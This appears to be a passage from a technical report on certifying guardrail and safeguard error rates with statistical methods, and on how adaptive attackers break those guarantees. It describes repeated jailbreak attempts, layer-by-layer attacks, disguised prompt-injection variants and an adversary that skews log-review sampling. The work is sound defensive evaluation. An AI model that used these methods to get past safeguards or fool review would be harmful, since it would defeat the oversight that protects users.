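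The list of a million settings also gives a tighter bound than the VC calculation when there are errors. For a setting with 6 misses in 3,000, the bound is about 1.0% from the list and 4.5% from the VC calculation. For 30 wrong blocks in 30,000, the bounds are about 0.23% and 0.68%.

The team must not set the candidate thresholds at the scores of the harmful test items, because the list would then depend on the test data. It can use round numbers or fixed quantiles of the benign training items' scores.

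### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn this correction into a general procedure. The developer trains the models on other data, fixes a list of settings and chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the error rate. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is above $\alpha$. If a setting misses $k$ of the $n$ harmful items, its p-value is the probability of $k$ or fewer misses at a true rate of exactly $\alpha$:

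$$\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le k].$$

The procedure certifies the settings whose p-values are small enough after a multiple-testing correction. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the test items, every certified setting has a true miss rate of at most $\alpha$. The developer may then pick any certified setting, such as the one with the fewest false blocks, without further correcting the limit on misses.

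The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the length of the list. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division. The team writes down a sequence of settings from strictest to loosest, tests each in turn at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that fails. In the running example with a limit of 0.1%, the team keeps loosening the setting as long as none of the 3,000 harmful items gets through.

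This is valid because the team can certify a setting whose true rate is above the limit only if it certifies the first such setting on the path. The path determines which setting that is before anyone sees the data, so the chance of certifying it is at most 5%. But a poorly ordered path can end the search before it reaches the useful settings. This may happen if the path loosens the probe first when the input classifier causes most of the false blocks. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning a good order from a separate part of the data.

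Learn-then-Test can also check both error rates at once. It uses the larger of a setting's two p-values, so the developer doesn't have to split the 5% between them. A bad setting exceeds at least one limit, and the test for that limit wrongly passes it at most 5% of the time. A frozen safeguard with no misses in 3,000 and 30 wrong blocks in 30,000 can therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is at most 0.10% and its wrong-block rate is at most 0.14%, provided the testers chose both limits beforehand. If they compute the bounds after seeing the counts, they still need to split the 5%.

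In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues tuned two thresholds for an image classifier, one that rejected unfamiliar images and one that controlled how many candidate labels it returned. They searched about a million pairs using 8,000 images and allowed a 10% chance of breaking a limit. A version of their method that passes the error allowance from each certified setting to its neighbours broke a limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits, so it used the full allowance. In the same paper, bounds that hold for every setting at once, as VC bounds do, performed poorly. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to such bounds solving a harder problem than the developer needs to.

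### Neyman–Pearson classification

For a single threshold, Neyman–Pearson classification gives the same kind of guarantee. It limits the rate of the more serious error and minimises the other. Minimising total errors, by contrast, favours whichever class is more common. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which the class subject to the serious error is half as common as the other. The classifier with the fewest total errors makes the serious error 25.7% of the time, while the Neyman–Pearson classifier stays at the chosen limit of 5%.

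The standard method, the umbrella algorithm, works with any classifier that produces a score. For a safeguard, the developer trains the classifier on the benign items and some of the harmful ones, then freezes it and scores the remaining harmful items. The sorted scores are the possible thresholds. The algorithm uses the binomial calculation above to pick the loosest one for which the probability of exceeding the limit is at most $\delta$.

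*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if the strictest threshold on the list fails that condition, all the others fail too. For a limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, this happens with fewer than 2,995 harmful items. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 10% as the algorithm's default for both the limit and $\delta$, so a safeguard team has to change both.

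A simpler approach is to choose a threshold at which the observed error rate equals the limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) reports simulations in which this fails to keep the true rate below the limit. In the running example, with a limit of 0.1%, this threshold would let through 3 of the 3,000 harmful items, and the true rate would be above 0.1% in about 65% of samples.

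### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, makes a weaker promise and permits a looser threshold. The developer again freezes the models and adjusts one setting, here the threshold of a single layer. If $k$ of $n$ harmful calibration items get through, the method chooses the loosest threshold for which

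$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next harmful item as a miss. For $n=3{,}000$ and a limit of 0.1%, $k$ can be at most 2. The method therefore puts the threshold at the third-lowest score, and a new item gets through only if it scores lower than that. Since the new item is equally likely to have any rank among the 3,001, the chance that it is one of the three lowest is 3 in 3,001, just under 0.1%.

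That chance is an average over both the calibration sample and the new item, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises. Once the developer has drawn one sample and set one threshold, the true false-pass rate may be higher or lower than 0.1%.

| How the team sets a threshold for a 0.1% limit | Harmful items it lets through, of 3,000 | Samples in which the true rate exceeds 0.1% |
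|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at most 0.1% | 3 | 65% |
| Conformal risk control | 2 | 42% |
| Neyman–Pearson or Learn-then-Test, 95% confidence | 0 | 5% |

Conformal risk control may suit a company that recalibrates every week and cares about its average rate over many weeks. If a company calibrates only once before a release, the true rate exceeds the limit in 42% of samples and is above 0.21% in 5% of samples. A safety claim about one particular release should therefore be based on a high-probability method.

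The method also requires that a stricter setting never miss an item that a looser setting blocks. Three thresholds meet this requirement if the team tightens them together along one path. The weights of a combined score usually don't, because shifting weight from one layer to another blocks some new items but misses others that were blocked before. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the average error can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

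Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to methods whose choice changes little when one item is added or removed. His general result for a fixed grid adds a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For 101 settings and 3,000 items, this term is about 4.4 percentage points, far too large for a limit of 0.1%.

### A calibration with 35 violations

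Ray tried conformal calibration on judges for AI agents in the same study where Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. Twenty-three judges, including open and closed language models and dedicated guard models, each scored 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks. Of these instructions, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were the goals of planted attacks. The judges could partly tell the two groups apart, with a randomly chosen attack scoring higher than a randomly chosen user task 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the judge.

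Ray repeatedly split the items in half, set each judge's threshold on one half (the calibration half) and measured errors on the other. With a 5% limit on misses, the method fell back on blocking all instructions for every judge, because the calibration half had too few violations. Half of 35 violations is 17 or 18, and with $n = 18$ the smallest possible value of $(k+1)/(n+1)$ is 1/19, or 5.3%, so no threshold could meet the limit, however good the judge. The calibration half needed at least 19 violations.

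At a limit of 10%, the formula allows no misses among the calibration items. The threshold then depends on the single lowest-scoring violation, which helps explain why Gemma-2-9B's false-block rate was so high. The confidence interval for that rate was also wide, from 66% to 90%. At 20%, the judge's observed miss rate was 13.8%, but the upper bound was 26.4%, so Ray didn't count that limit as certified.

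Calibrating for an agent that takes many steps requires even more data. To keep the chance of an unsafe episode below 5% over ten steps, Ray's basic theorem requires a limit of 0.5% per step. Under the formula, that limit requires at least 199 violations. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids dividing the limit by the number of steps.

### How repeated tests wear out a holdout

All these procedures assume that the developer decides what to test before seeing any results. A team breaks that assumption when it repeatedly tests and repairs its safeguard using the same holdout, which is labelled data kept out of training and tuning.

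A single repair based on holdout failures can make the holdout's error bound invalid. Suppose a safeguard with a true false-pass rate of 1% misses 30 of the 3,000 items. If the team adds rules that block exactly those 30 prompts, the next test shows no misses and a nominal bound of 0.10%, but the rate on new items is still 1%. A real repair generalises better, but retesting on the same items can't show by how much. Bhardwaj and colleagues had made such repairs before new kinds of breakage got through their agent gates.

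A holdout becomes unreliable faster when the team learns more from each test. Suppose the team tests 20 releases and learns nothing about the holdout except the test results. If each result is only pass or fail, there are two possible second releases, four possible third releases and so on, about a million in all. The team could in principle have listed them all in advance, so the correction for a fixed list of that size applies.

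| What the team learns from each of 20 tests | Releases the bound must cover | Bound after no misses in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 0.20% |
| Pass or fail, continuing after a pass | about 1 million | 0.56% |
| The number of misses | about $3{,}001^{19}$ | 5.0% |
| Which items it missed | astronomically many | no useful bound |

Stopping at the first pass requires a much smaller statistical correction because each release can be reached through only one sequence of earlier results, in which every test failed. A team that wants to use a holdout many times should therefore have someone else run the tests and report only whether each release met the target. Engineers who need to read failed prompts can take them from a separate development set.

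*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that gives more informative answers. It compares a model's average result on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the method returns the training figure, which the team could have computed anyway, so the team learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise and uses up part of a limited budget. The noise and the budget prevent the team from learning the quirks of individual holdout items. A team that rarely overfits can ask very many questions before the budget runs out. However, the guarantee allows a fixed absolute error, which with 3,000 items would be far larger than a false-pass rate of 0.1%.

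### CPS and CRISP

Jawad and colleagues apply both a fixed list and a reusable holdout to guardrails. Their prompted language model gives a verdict without a score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can only change the wording of the prompt. The developer tries to let through as many benign items as possible while keeping the false-pass rate below a chosen limit. They use 90% confidence for that limit instead of 95%.

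The data is split into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. The first procedure, CPS, draws 20 random samples from the training data and runs an automatic prompt optimiser on each, producing 20 candidate prompts. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each candidate on the harmful certification items, allowing each bound a failure probability of 10% divided by 20, or 0.5%. Of the prompts whose bounds are within the limit, CPS picks the one that passes the most benign certification items. If no prompt meets the limit, it returns nothing.

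The second procedure, CRISP, writes new prompts in response to earlier results. In each of 20 rounds, it has a language model rewrite the best certified prompt to block fewer benign training items, and the most promising uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. The model sees examples only from the training data.

To certify these prompts, CRISP uses Guess-and-Check, a reusable-holdout method that Rogers and colleagues published in 2020. Guess-and-Check first computes a bound from the harmful training items. If that bound is above the limit, it rejects the prompt without consulting the certification items. Otherwise, it computes a second bound from the certification items. If the training bound is higher, it releases that bound, which reveals to the search only that the check succeeded. If not, it releases a rounded version of the certification miss rate plus a safety margin, and records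 a failure.

Each check uses part of the 10% allowance. The first check gets 3.7% and the eleventh, if all the earlier ones succeeded, only 0.03%. Failures reduce later shares further because they reveal more, which increases the number of possible histories. The search stops when no valid margin remains. The proof uses a count of the tree of possible prompts, similar to the one in the table above, to show that the failure probabilities across all branches add up to at most 10%.

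Jawad and colleagues tested the procedures on four datasets. BIPIA contains outside text with hidden instructions, and Deepset contains direct prompt injections and jailbreaks. The other two cover answers that leak a system prompt or disclose private information. The table gives the results on BIPIA's test items for two judge models, listing the false-pass rate first and the false-block rate second.

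| Judge | Limit on misses | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 10% | 6%, 16% | 2%, 42% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 20% | 12%, 14% | 11%, 14% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 30% | 25%, 12% | 20%, 14% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10% | none certified | 1%, 22% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 20% | none certified | 14%, 15% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 30% | 17%, 14% | 18%, 11% |

Across BIPIA and Deepset, CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 combinations of judge, dataset and limit, and CPS did so in eight. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test items. The prompts certified for the two kinds of leak also stayed within their limit of 30%. By contrast, prompts that three ordinary optimisers produced for gpt-4o-mini missed 19% to 37% of BIPIA's attacks.

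A single test can't show how often the guarantee holds, so the researchers also reran CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA. At a limit of 20%, it certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the limit on their test items. At 30%, all 50 prompts met the limit. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits, so the method is cautious. The splits overlapped because they came from one pool of examples, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate samples.

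The limits are also at least 100 times looser than the 0.1% in the running example. BIPIA's certification set had 903 harmful items, so even a CPS prompt that missed none of them would have a bound of 0.59%. On Deepset, with 149 harmful items, CPS can certify a 10% limit only for a prompt that misses at most five (3.4%).

The guarantee for benign items is weaker still. CRISP does not use the benign certification items until it makes its final choice. For BIPIA, the proof shows that the chosen prompt is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified one, with a further 10% chance of error.

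### Reused benchmarks and probing attackers

In practice, reusing public test sets seems to have done less damage than these worst-case calculations allow. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) describes new test sets built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, and their lead tended to grow. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test items, later gains should have shrunk on new data. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the new images being slightly harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little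 evidence of substantial overfitting.

This is only mildly reassuring for safeguards. An overfitting effect of 0.1 percentage points would go unnoticed on a benchmark where models get 20% of the answers wrong, but it would double a false-pass rate of 0.1%. Safeguard teams also often patch their systems against the exact test items they missed, which exposes far more of the test set than a leaderboard score does.

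When a developer overuses a holdout, the safeguard comes to depend on the test data, but new harmful items may still come from $D_H$, as the bound assumes. The team can then correct the problem by drawing a fresh sample. With an attacker, the new items depend on the safeguard, because the attacker chooses them in response to it. A fresh sample from $D_H$ then gives a correct bound for a population that the attacker isn't drawing from.

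Jawad and colleagues ran a small test of this second problem, which their guarantee explicitly doesn't cover. They took 30 attacks from BIPIA and prepared many altered versions of each, using scrambled letters, odd capitals, harmless padding and similar disguises. An attack counted as successful if the guardrail allowed any version. A prompt from MIPROv2, one of the ordinary optimisers, had missed 37% of the original test attacks, but in this test the success rate reached 80% within 40 versions. With CRISP's strictest prompt, no more than two of the 30 attacks (7%) succeeded within 100 versions, though that result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%, and the prompt also blocked 42% of benign items. The researchers prepared the same versions in advance for every guardrail, so the test didn't cover attackers who use a guardrail's answers to choose what to try next.

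## How adaptive probing breaks the assumptions

Suppose the safeguard in the running example blocks all 3,000 harmful test items, which gives an upper bound of 0.10% on its false-pass rate. After the company releases the safeguard, an adaptive adversary, someone who chooses each query after seeing its earlier answers, starts to probe it. The bound is still correct, because neither the safeguard nor $D_H$ has changed, but the adversary's queries aren't random draws from $D_H$.

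### The attacker chooses the distribution

If an attacker draws harmful queries from some other distribution $A$, the success rate per query is

$$p_A=\Pr_{x\sim A}[\text{safeguard passes }x].$$

If even one harmful item gets through, $p_A$ can be as high as 100%, whatever $p$ is. If $D_H$ were uniform over a billion prompts, a false-pass rate of 0.1% would let a million of them through, and an attacker who knows one of them can send it every time. The test also provides no information about items that $D_H$ never produces, such as prompts that use a disguise invented after the release.

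An attacker can succeed more often than the overall miss rate suggests, even using only kinds of attack that $D_H$ already includes. Suppose one kind makes up 1% of $D_H$ and accounts for all the misses. If the overall miss rate is 0.1%, the miss rate for that kind is 10%, so an attacker who uses only that kind gets through on 10% of attempts. The test set would contain only about 30 such items, and even if the safeguard caught all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate for that kind would be 9.5%.

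Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, point out that learning algorithms usually assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and that an adaptive adversary violates this assumption. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered pipeline with a false-block rate of up to 15% and tested it against an attacker who could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. Conventional attacks had a success rate of 0%, while attacks aimed at the layers in turn had a success rate of 71%. A bound computed from the conventional attacks would have been valid only for attacks of that kind and would not have predicted the 71%.

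Adaptive probing affects the false-block bound less. Ordinary users also react to the safeguard, for instance by rewording blocked requests, so live benign traffic won't match $D_B$ exactly. But few of them search for harmless requests that the safeguard blocks, so the mismatch is ordinary drift, which a fresh sample of benign traffic can correct.

### One success is enough

Suppose now that the attacker does draw independently from $D_H$, so that every attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

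$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At a false-pass rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. The chance is the same 95% if the 3,000 attempts come from a thousand people who try three times each.

Testing a safeguard on 3,000 items without a miss certifies a miss rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a safeguard with a miss rate of 0.1% would have missed at least one item with probability 95%. An attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did therefore has a 95% chance of at least one success against a safeguard whose true miss rate equals its certified bound.

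To keep the attacker's chance of any success in 3,000 attempts below 5%, the safeguard needs a false-pass rate of about 0.0017%. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence requires testing about 175,000 harmful items without a miss. For any number of attempts, testers need about 58 harmful items per attempt, all correctly blocked, even if the attacker's attempts are random draws from the test distribution.

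Some harmful projects require more than one answer. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success but only an 18% chance of at least five. With 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least five rises to 97%. The number of successes an attacker needs depends on the harm and can't be determined from the test data.

### Attempts on the same request

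The formula treats every attempt as a new draw. But an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request will keep retrying it, and some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose the 0.1% average comes from 1% of requests that succeed one time in ten and 99% that never succeed. After 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen request, the attacker's chance of success is 1%, while the formula gives 63%. The 63% figure is correct for an attacker who will accept any harmful answer and switches to a new request each time.

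In general, if $\theta$ is the chance that one attempt on a request succeeds, and it varies between requests, the average chance that all $N$ attempts fail is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(1-\theta)^N\bigr]\ \ge\ \bigl(1-\mathbb E[\theta]\bigr)^N.$$

This is Eckhardt and Lee's inequality with attempts in place of layers. Repeated attempts fail together on hard requests, just as layers miss the same hard items.

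Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that $\theta$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and that attempts on any one request are independent. For large $N$, the share of requests on which all attempts fail is then approximately

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

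where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Failures decline as a power of $N$, not exponentially. With $\alpha=0.4$, halving the share of requests that hold out takes nearly six times as many attempts, and with $\alpha=0.1$ it takes about a thousand times as many. A larger $\alpha$ therefore means faster growth in the attacker's success, although one passage of the paper has this the wrong way round.

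The researchers tested the beta model on 159 harmful requests with three existing attack methods and two language models. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Applying $1-(1-\hat\theta)^N$ to each request's observed success rate $\hat\theta$ was off by 12 points. This formula underestimates success because it gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts zero chance of ever succeeding. In one case, the formula's prediction was 77%, the beta model's was 89% and the true figure was 93%.

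Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method did worse than another on single attempts but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. A test that gives each request one attempt can therefore rank attacks, and presumably safeguards, in the wrong order. The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply only to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and grader, and the researchers warn that changing the requests may change the whole extrapolation.

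### Attempts that build on earlier answers

The beta model still assumes that the attacker learns nothing. Write $p_t$ for the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds after $t-1$ failures. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-p_t).$$

If the attacker keeps sending near-copies of a failed query, $p_t$ falls, because each failure is evidence that this request or approach is unlikely to succeed, but $p_t$ rises if the attacker uses the failures to write better queries.

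The next table compares three hypothetical attackers who each have a 0.1% chance of success on the first attempt. The middle column uses a beta distribution with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=99.9$. In the last column, each failure makes the next attempt 1% more likely to succeed than the one before, so 0.1% becomes 0.101%, and so on.

| Attempts | Independent draws | One fixed request, difficulty varies | Attacker improves by 1% per failure |
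|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 16% |
| 300 | 26% | 13% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% | nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 29% | nearly 100% |

A single-attempt test can't distinguish these attackers, because their first-attempt success rates are identical. How fast an attacker improves depends on the attacker and on how much each answer reveals. The formula for independent draws therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often repeated probing succeeds.

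Jawad and colleagues' small test of altered attacks fits the middle column better than the first. If each version had independently had a 37% chance of success, the MIPROv2 prompt's original miss rate, nearly every attack would have got through within 40 versions. Only 80% did. Altered versions may get through less often than the originals, but variation in difficulty probably explains much of the gap.

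Dependence also means the defender can't count an attacker's attempts as independent tests of the safeguard. If someone makes 3,000 attempts and the safeguard blocks them all, the defender can't enter $n=3{,}000$ in the zero-miss formula. The attempts may be variations on a few ideas, and one person chose them rather than sampling them from $D_H$.

### The worst query instead of the average one

An average false-pass rate can conceal a few queries that almost always succeed. Because language models sample their answers at random, each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* treats the largest of these probabilities as the quantity to forecast. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose risk is at most $\tau$, the chance that the worst of $n$ queries exceeds $\tau$ is

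$$1-F(\tau)^n,$$

as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) derives for queries drawn from one distribution. Suppose one query in 10,000 has a risk above 50%. Then 10,000 queries include at least one of these with probability 63%, even though they add as little as 0.005 percentage points to the average risk. The study estimates $F$ from measured risks on an evaluation set. It tested the forecasts on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the items for evaluation and the rest to represent deployment.

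The estimate of $F$ becomes unreliable when there are many more queries in deployment than in the evaluation, because the evaluation set may contain none of the riskiest ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates to them using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes maxima. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of the unwanted behaviour on a query so risky that only one query in $n$ is riskier. The method assumes that $-\ln Q(n)$ falls as a power of $n$ and estimates the power from the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation.

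Suppose $Q(100)$ is one in a million and the fitted power is $-0.2$. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 13.8 at $n=100$ to 2.2 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$, and the forecast for $Q$ at a million queries is 11%. A team that looked only at the first 100 queries would have found nothing alarming. But the forecast depends on ten data points, and the paper cautions that it is sensitive to the evaluation set used, which may also be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

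Both methods suit a company that expects a large volume of ordinary traffic and wants to know how bad the worst query will be. Against an attacker, they have the same weakness as the average, because they forecast the worst of $n$ random queries, and an attacker who searches well may find an equally bad query after far fewer.

### When the attacker also shapes the evidence

After release, a company may log exchanges and have reviewers read a random sample. If much of the log is probing, an attacker has chosen the population the reviewers sample from. The attacker may also find out which exchanges the reviewers read, for example because a suspension soon follows.

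Ben-Eliezer and Yogev study this situation as a game between an adversary and a sampler. In each round, the adversary submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary learns the decision before choosing the next item. At the end, the sample is compared with the whole stream. The aim is only to describe the stream the adversary produced, rather than to estimate a rate under $D_H$.

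The sample remains useful for a frozen safeguard. Suppose the log contains 100,000 exchanges and the company reviews each with probability 3%, independently of everything else. The reviewers read about 3,000 exchanges and find no misses. If the log contained 99 or more misses, the first 99 must all have escaped review, which has probability $0.97^{99}$, or 4.9%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the log contains at most 98 misses, or about 0.10% of the exchanges. This holds for any attacker strategy, because the company decides whether to review an exchange only after the attacker has sent it.

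Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove a more general result for any fixed set of items, such as those the safeguard wrongly passes. They track the difference between the set's estimated share and its true share as the stream grows. Each new item in the set raises the estimate if the sampler keeps it and lowers it relative to the truth if not, and the expected change is zero. A process like this is called a martingale, and it stays close to its starting point with high probability even when its steps aren't independent. To estimate the set's share to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a sample of

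$$k\ge\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

items is enough. For 3,000 items and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is about 5 percentage points. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the formula is loose for rare events, and the direct argument is much better when the reviewers find no misses.

Either result describes only past exchanges. An attacker who has just found a query that works can send it repeatedly and fill the next log with it.

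### How a sample can misrepresent the stream

The guarantee for one fixed set doesn't necessarily hold when a company uses the reviewed exchanges to choose a threshold. With independent draws, the family of single thresholds is the easiest to handle because its VC dimension is 1. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev construct an adversary that defeats random sampling even for this family.

The items are numbers between 0 and 1, which here stand for a layer's scores. The adversary tracks a range and always submits its midpoint. If the sampler keeps the item, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range. Otherwise, it moves to the lower half.

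| Round | Working range | Item submitted | Does the sampler keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | no |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | yes |
| 5 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 0.34375 | no |

After every round, each item in the sample is smaller than every item outside it. Here, all the sampled items are below 0.33, but only 40% of the stream is below that value. The sample's median, or any other summary of where its scores lie, can therefore be a very poor estimate for the whole stream.

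If the two directions are reversed, the sample consists of the highest scores. If a company reviewed 3% of such a log and set its threshold at the lowest reviewed score, it would block every reviewed exchange and pass the other 97%. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) shows that essentially the same strategy defeats reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number of items and replaces old ones at random as new ones arrive.

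The VC inequality doesn't apply to this game because its proof counts patterns of verdicts on a fixed set of items. Here, a different random decision in round 2 would have led the adversary to submit different items in rounds 3, 4 and 5.

The adversary can do this only by learning which items the sampler keeps. If a company keeps secret which exchanges it samples and doesn't change the safeguard in response to the reviews, the adversary's queries can depend on the safeguard's answers but not on the sampling. The sample then represents the log as well as it would if the entire log had been written in advance, and the VC dimension is again the right measure.

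### Littlestone dimension

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) show in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that sampling works against every adversary in this game exactly when the family of classifiers has a finite Littlestone dimension.

The Littlestone dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner by choosing items one at a time, when some classifier in the family fits all the labels. Suppose a layer gives each item a whole-number score from 1 to 7 and blocks items at or above an unknown threshold. There are eight possible classifiers, including one that blocks nothing. The adversary shows the learner three items and declares each prediction wrong. The first item has score 4. If its correct label is "block", the threshold is at most 4 and the second item has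 score 2. If it is "pass", the threshold is above 4 and the second item has score 6. Two classifiers then remain, and the third item has the one score on which they disagree, for example 3 if the labels were "block" on 4 and "pass" on 2.

The adversary can therefore force three mistakes. It can't force a fourth, so the Littlestone dimension is 3. A learner that always predicts the majority verdict of the remaining classifiers rules out at least half of them with each mistake, which leaves only one of the eight after three mistakes.

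Alon and colleagues define the dimension with a tree of such choices. Each branching point has an item, its two branches are the item's two possible labels, and for each path from top to bottom, some classifier must agree with all the labels along it. The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree of this kind. In the tree for the seven scores, 4 is at the top, 2 and 6 are on the next level, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 are at the bottom.

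For the VC dimension, the family must produce every pattern of labels on one fixed set of items. The Littlestone dimension uses a tree instead, so the adversary can choose each item based on the earlier labels. This makes the Littlestone dimension at least as large as the VC dimension, and it can be much larger. With $N$ possible scores, the family of thresholds has a VC dimension of 1 and a Littlestone dimension of $\log_2(N+1)$, rounded down. If the scores can be any real numbers, the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

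Some families are equally easy to learn by both measures. The family of blocklists that match at most 50 exact prompts has a VC dimension and a Littlestone dimension of 50, however many prompts are possible. A learner that predicts "pass" for each prompt until it sees that prompt blocked makes at most 50 mistakes.

For a family with a finite Littlestone dimension $d$, Alon and colleagues prove that a sample of size

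$$k=O\!\left(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

estimates the share of the stream that each classifier in the family blocks to within $\varepsilon$. The formula has the same form as the best VC bound for independent draws, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension. The $O$ stands for a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, so testers can't use it to compute a bound for a particular log.

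The dependence on $d$ is necessary. If a family has Littlestone dimension $d$, an adversary can use the tree to build a stream of $d$ items, of which the sampler keeps $k$, so that some classifier in the family blocks every item outside the sample and none in it. That classifier blocks a share $1-k/d$ of the stream, but the share estimated from the sample is zero. With $d=32$ and $k=8$, for example, the true share is 75%.

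The theorem also connects sampling with online learning, in which a learner predicts each item's label and then sees the correct one. A family of classifiers is online learnable if the learner's expected number of mistakes beyond those of the family's best classifier grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension $d$ is finite, and the smallest achievable excess over $T$ rounds is proportional to $\sqrt{dT}$. If developers update a safeguard after every labelled exchange, this result limits how many errors accumulate, but a single error may be enough for the attacker.

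### How much precision these constructions need

The halving strategy uses up numerical precision quickly. A stream of 3,000 items can require scores with 3,000 binary digits. A 32-bit score has at most about 4.3 billion possible values, so the adversary runs out of distinct scores after about 32 halvings.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev reduce the requirement by placing each item near the top of the range, so the range shrinks less when the sampler rejects an item, as it usually does. Their theorem still assumes between $n^{6\ln n}$ and $2^{n/2}$ possible values for a stream of $n$ items, and *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023) gives the same bounds. For $n=3{,}000$, this is between about $10^{167}$ and $10^{451}$ values. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe the attack as "theoretical only". A real attacker would also need to hit particular scores almost exactly, and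 a safeguard that returns only pass or block doesn't reveal the scores.

They also prove a positive result for any finite family of $M$ classifiers. A reservoir sample of

$$k\ge\frac{2\bigl(\ln M+\ln(2/\delta)\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

items represents the stream to within $\varepsilon$ for every classifier in the family at once, whatever the adversary does. Unlike the formula with the Littlestone dimension, this one has explicit constants. The table applies it at 95% confidence to a company that uses a sampled log to choose its settings.

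| What the company chooses from the sampled log | Possible classifiers | Error with 3,000 sampled items | Items needed for an error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5.0 points | about 74,000 |
| One threshold, from 101 round values | 101 | 7.4 points | about 166,000 |
| One threshold, any 32-bit value | $2^{32}$ | 13 points | about 517,000 |
| Three thresholds, any 32-bit values | $2^{96}$ | 22 points | about 1.4 million |
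| A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a threshold, 16 bits each | $2^{65{,}552}$ | no guarantee | about 909 million |

Limited precision in the thresholds largely removes the danger of the construction, and choosing them from a short list of round values reduces it further. None of the guarantees in the table is nearly tight enough for a false-pass rate of 0.1%.

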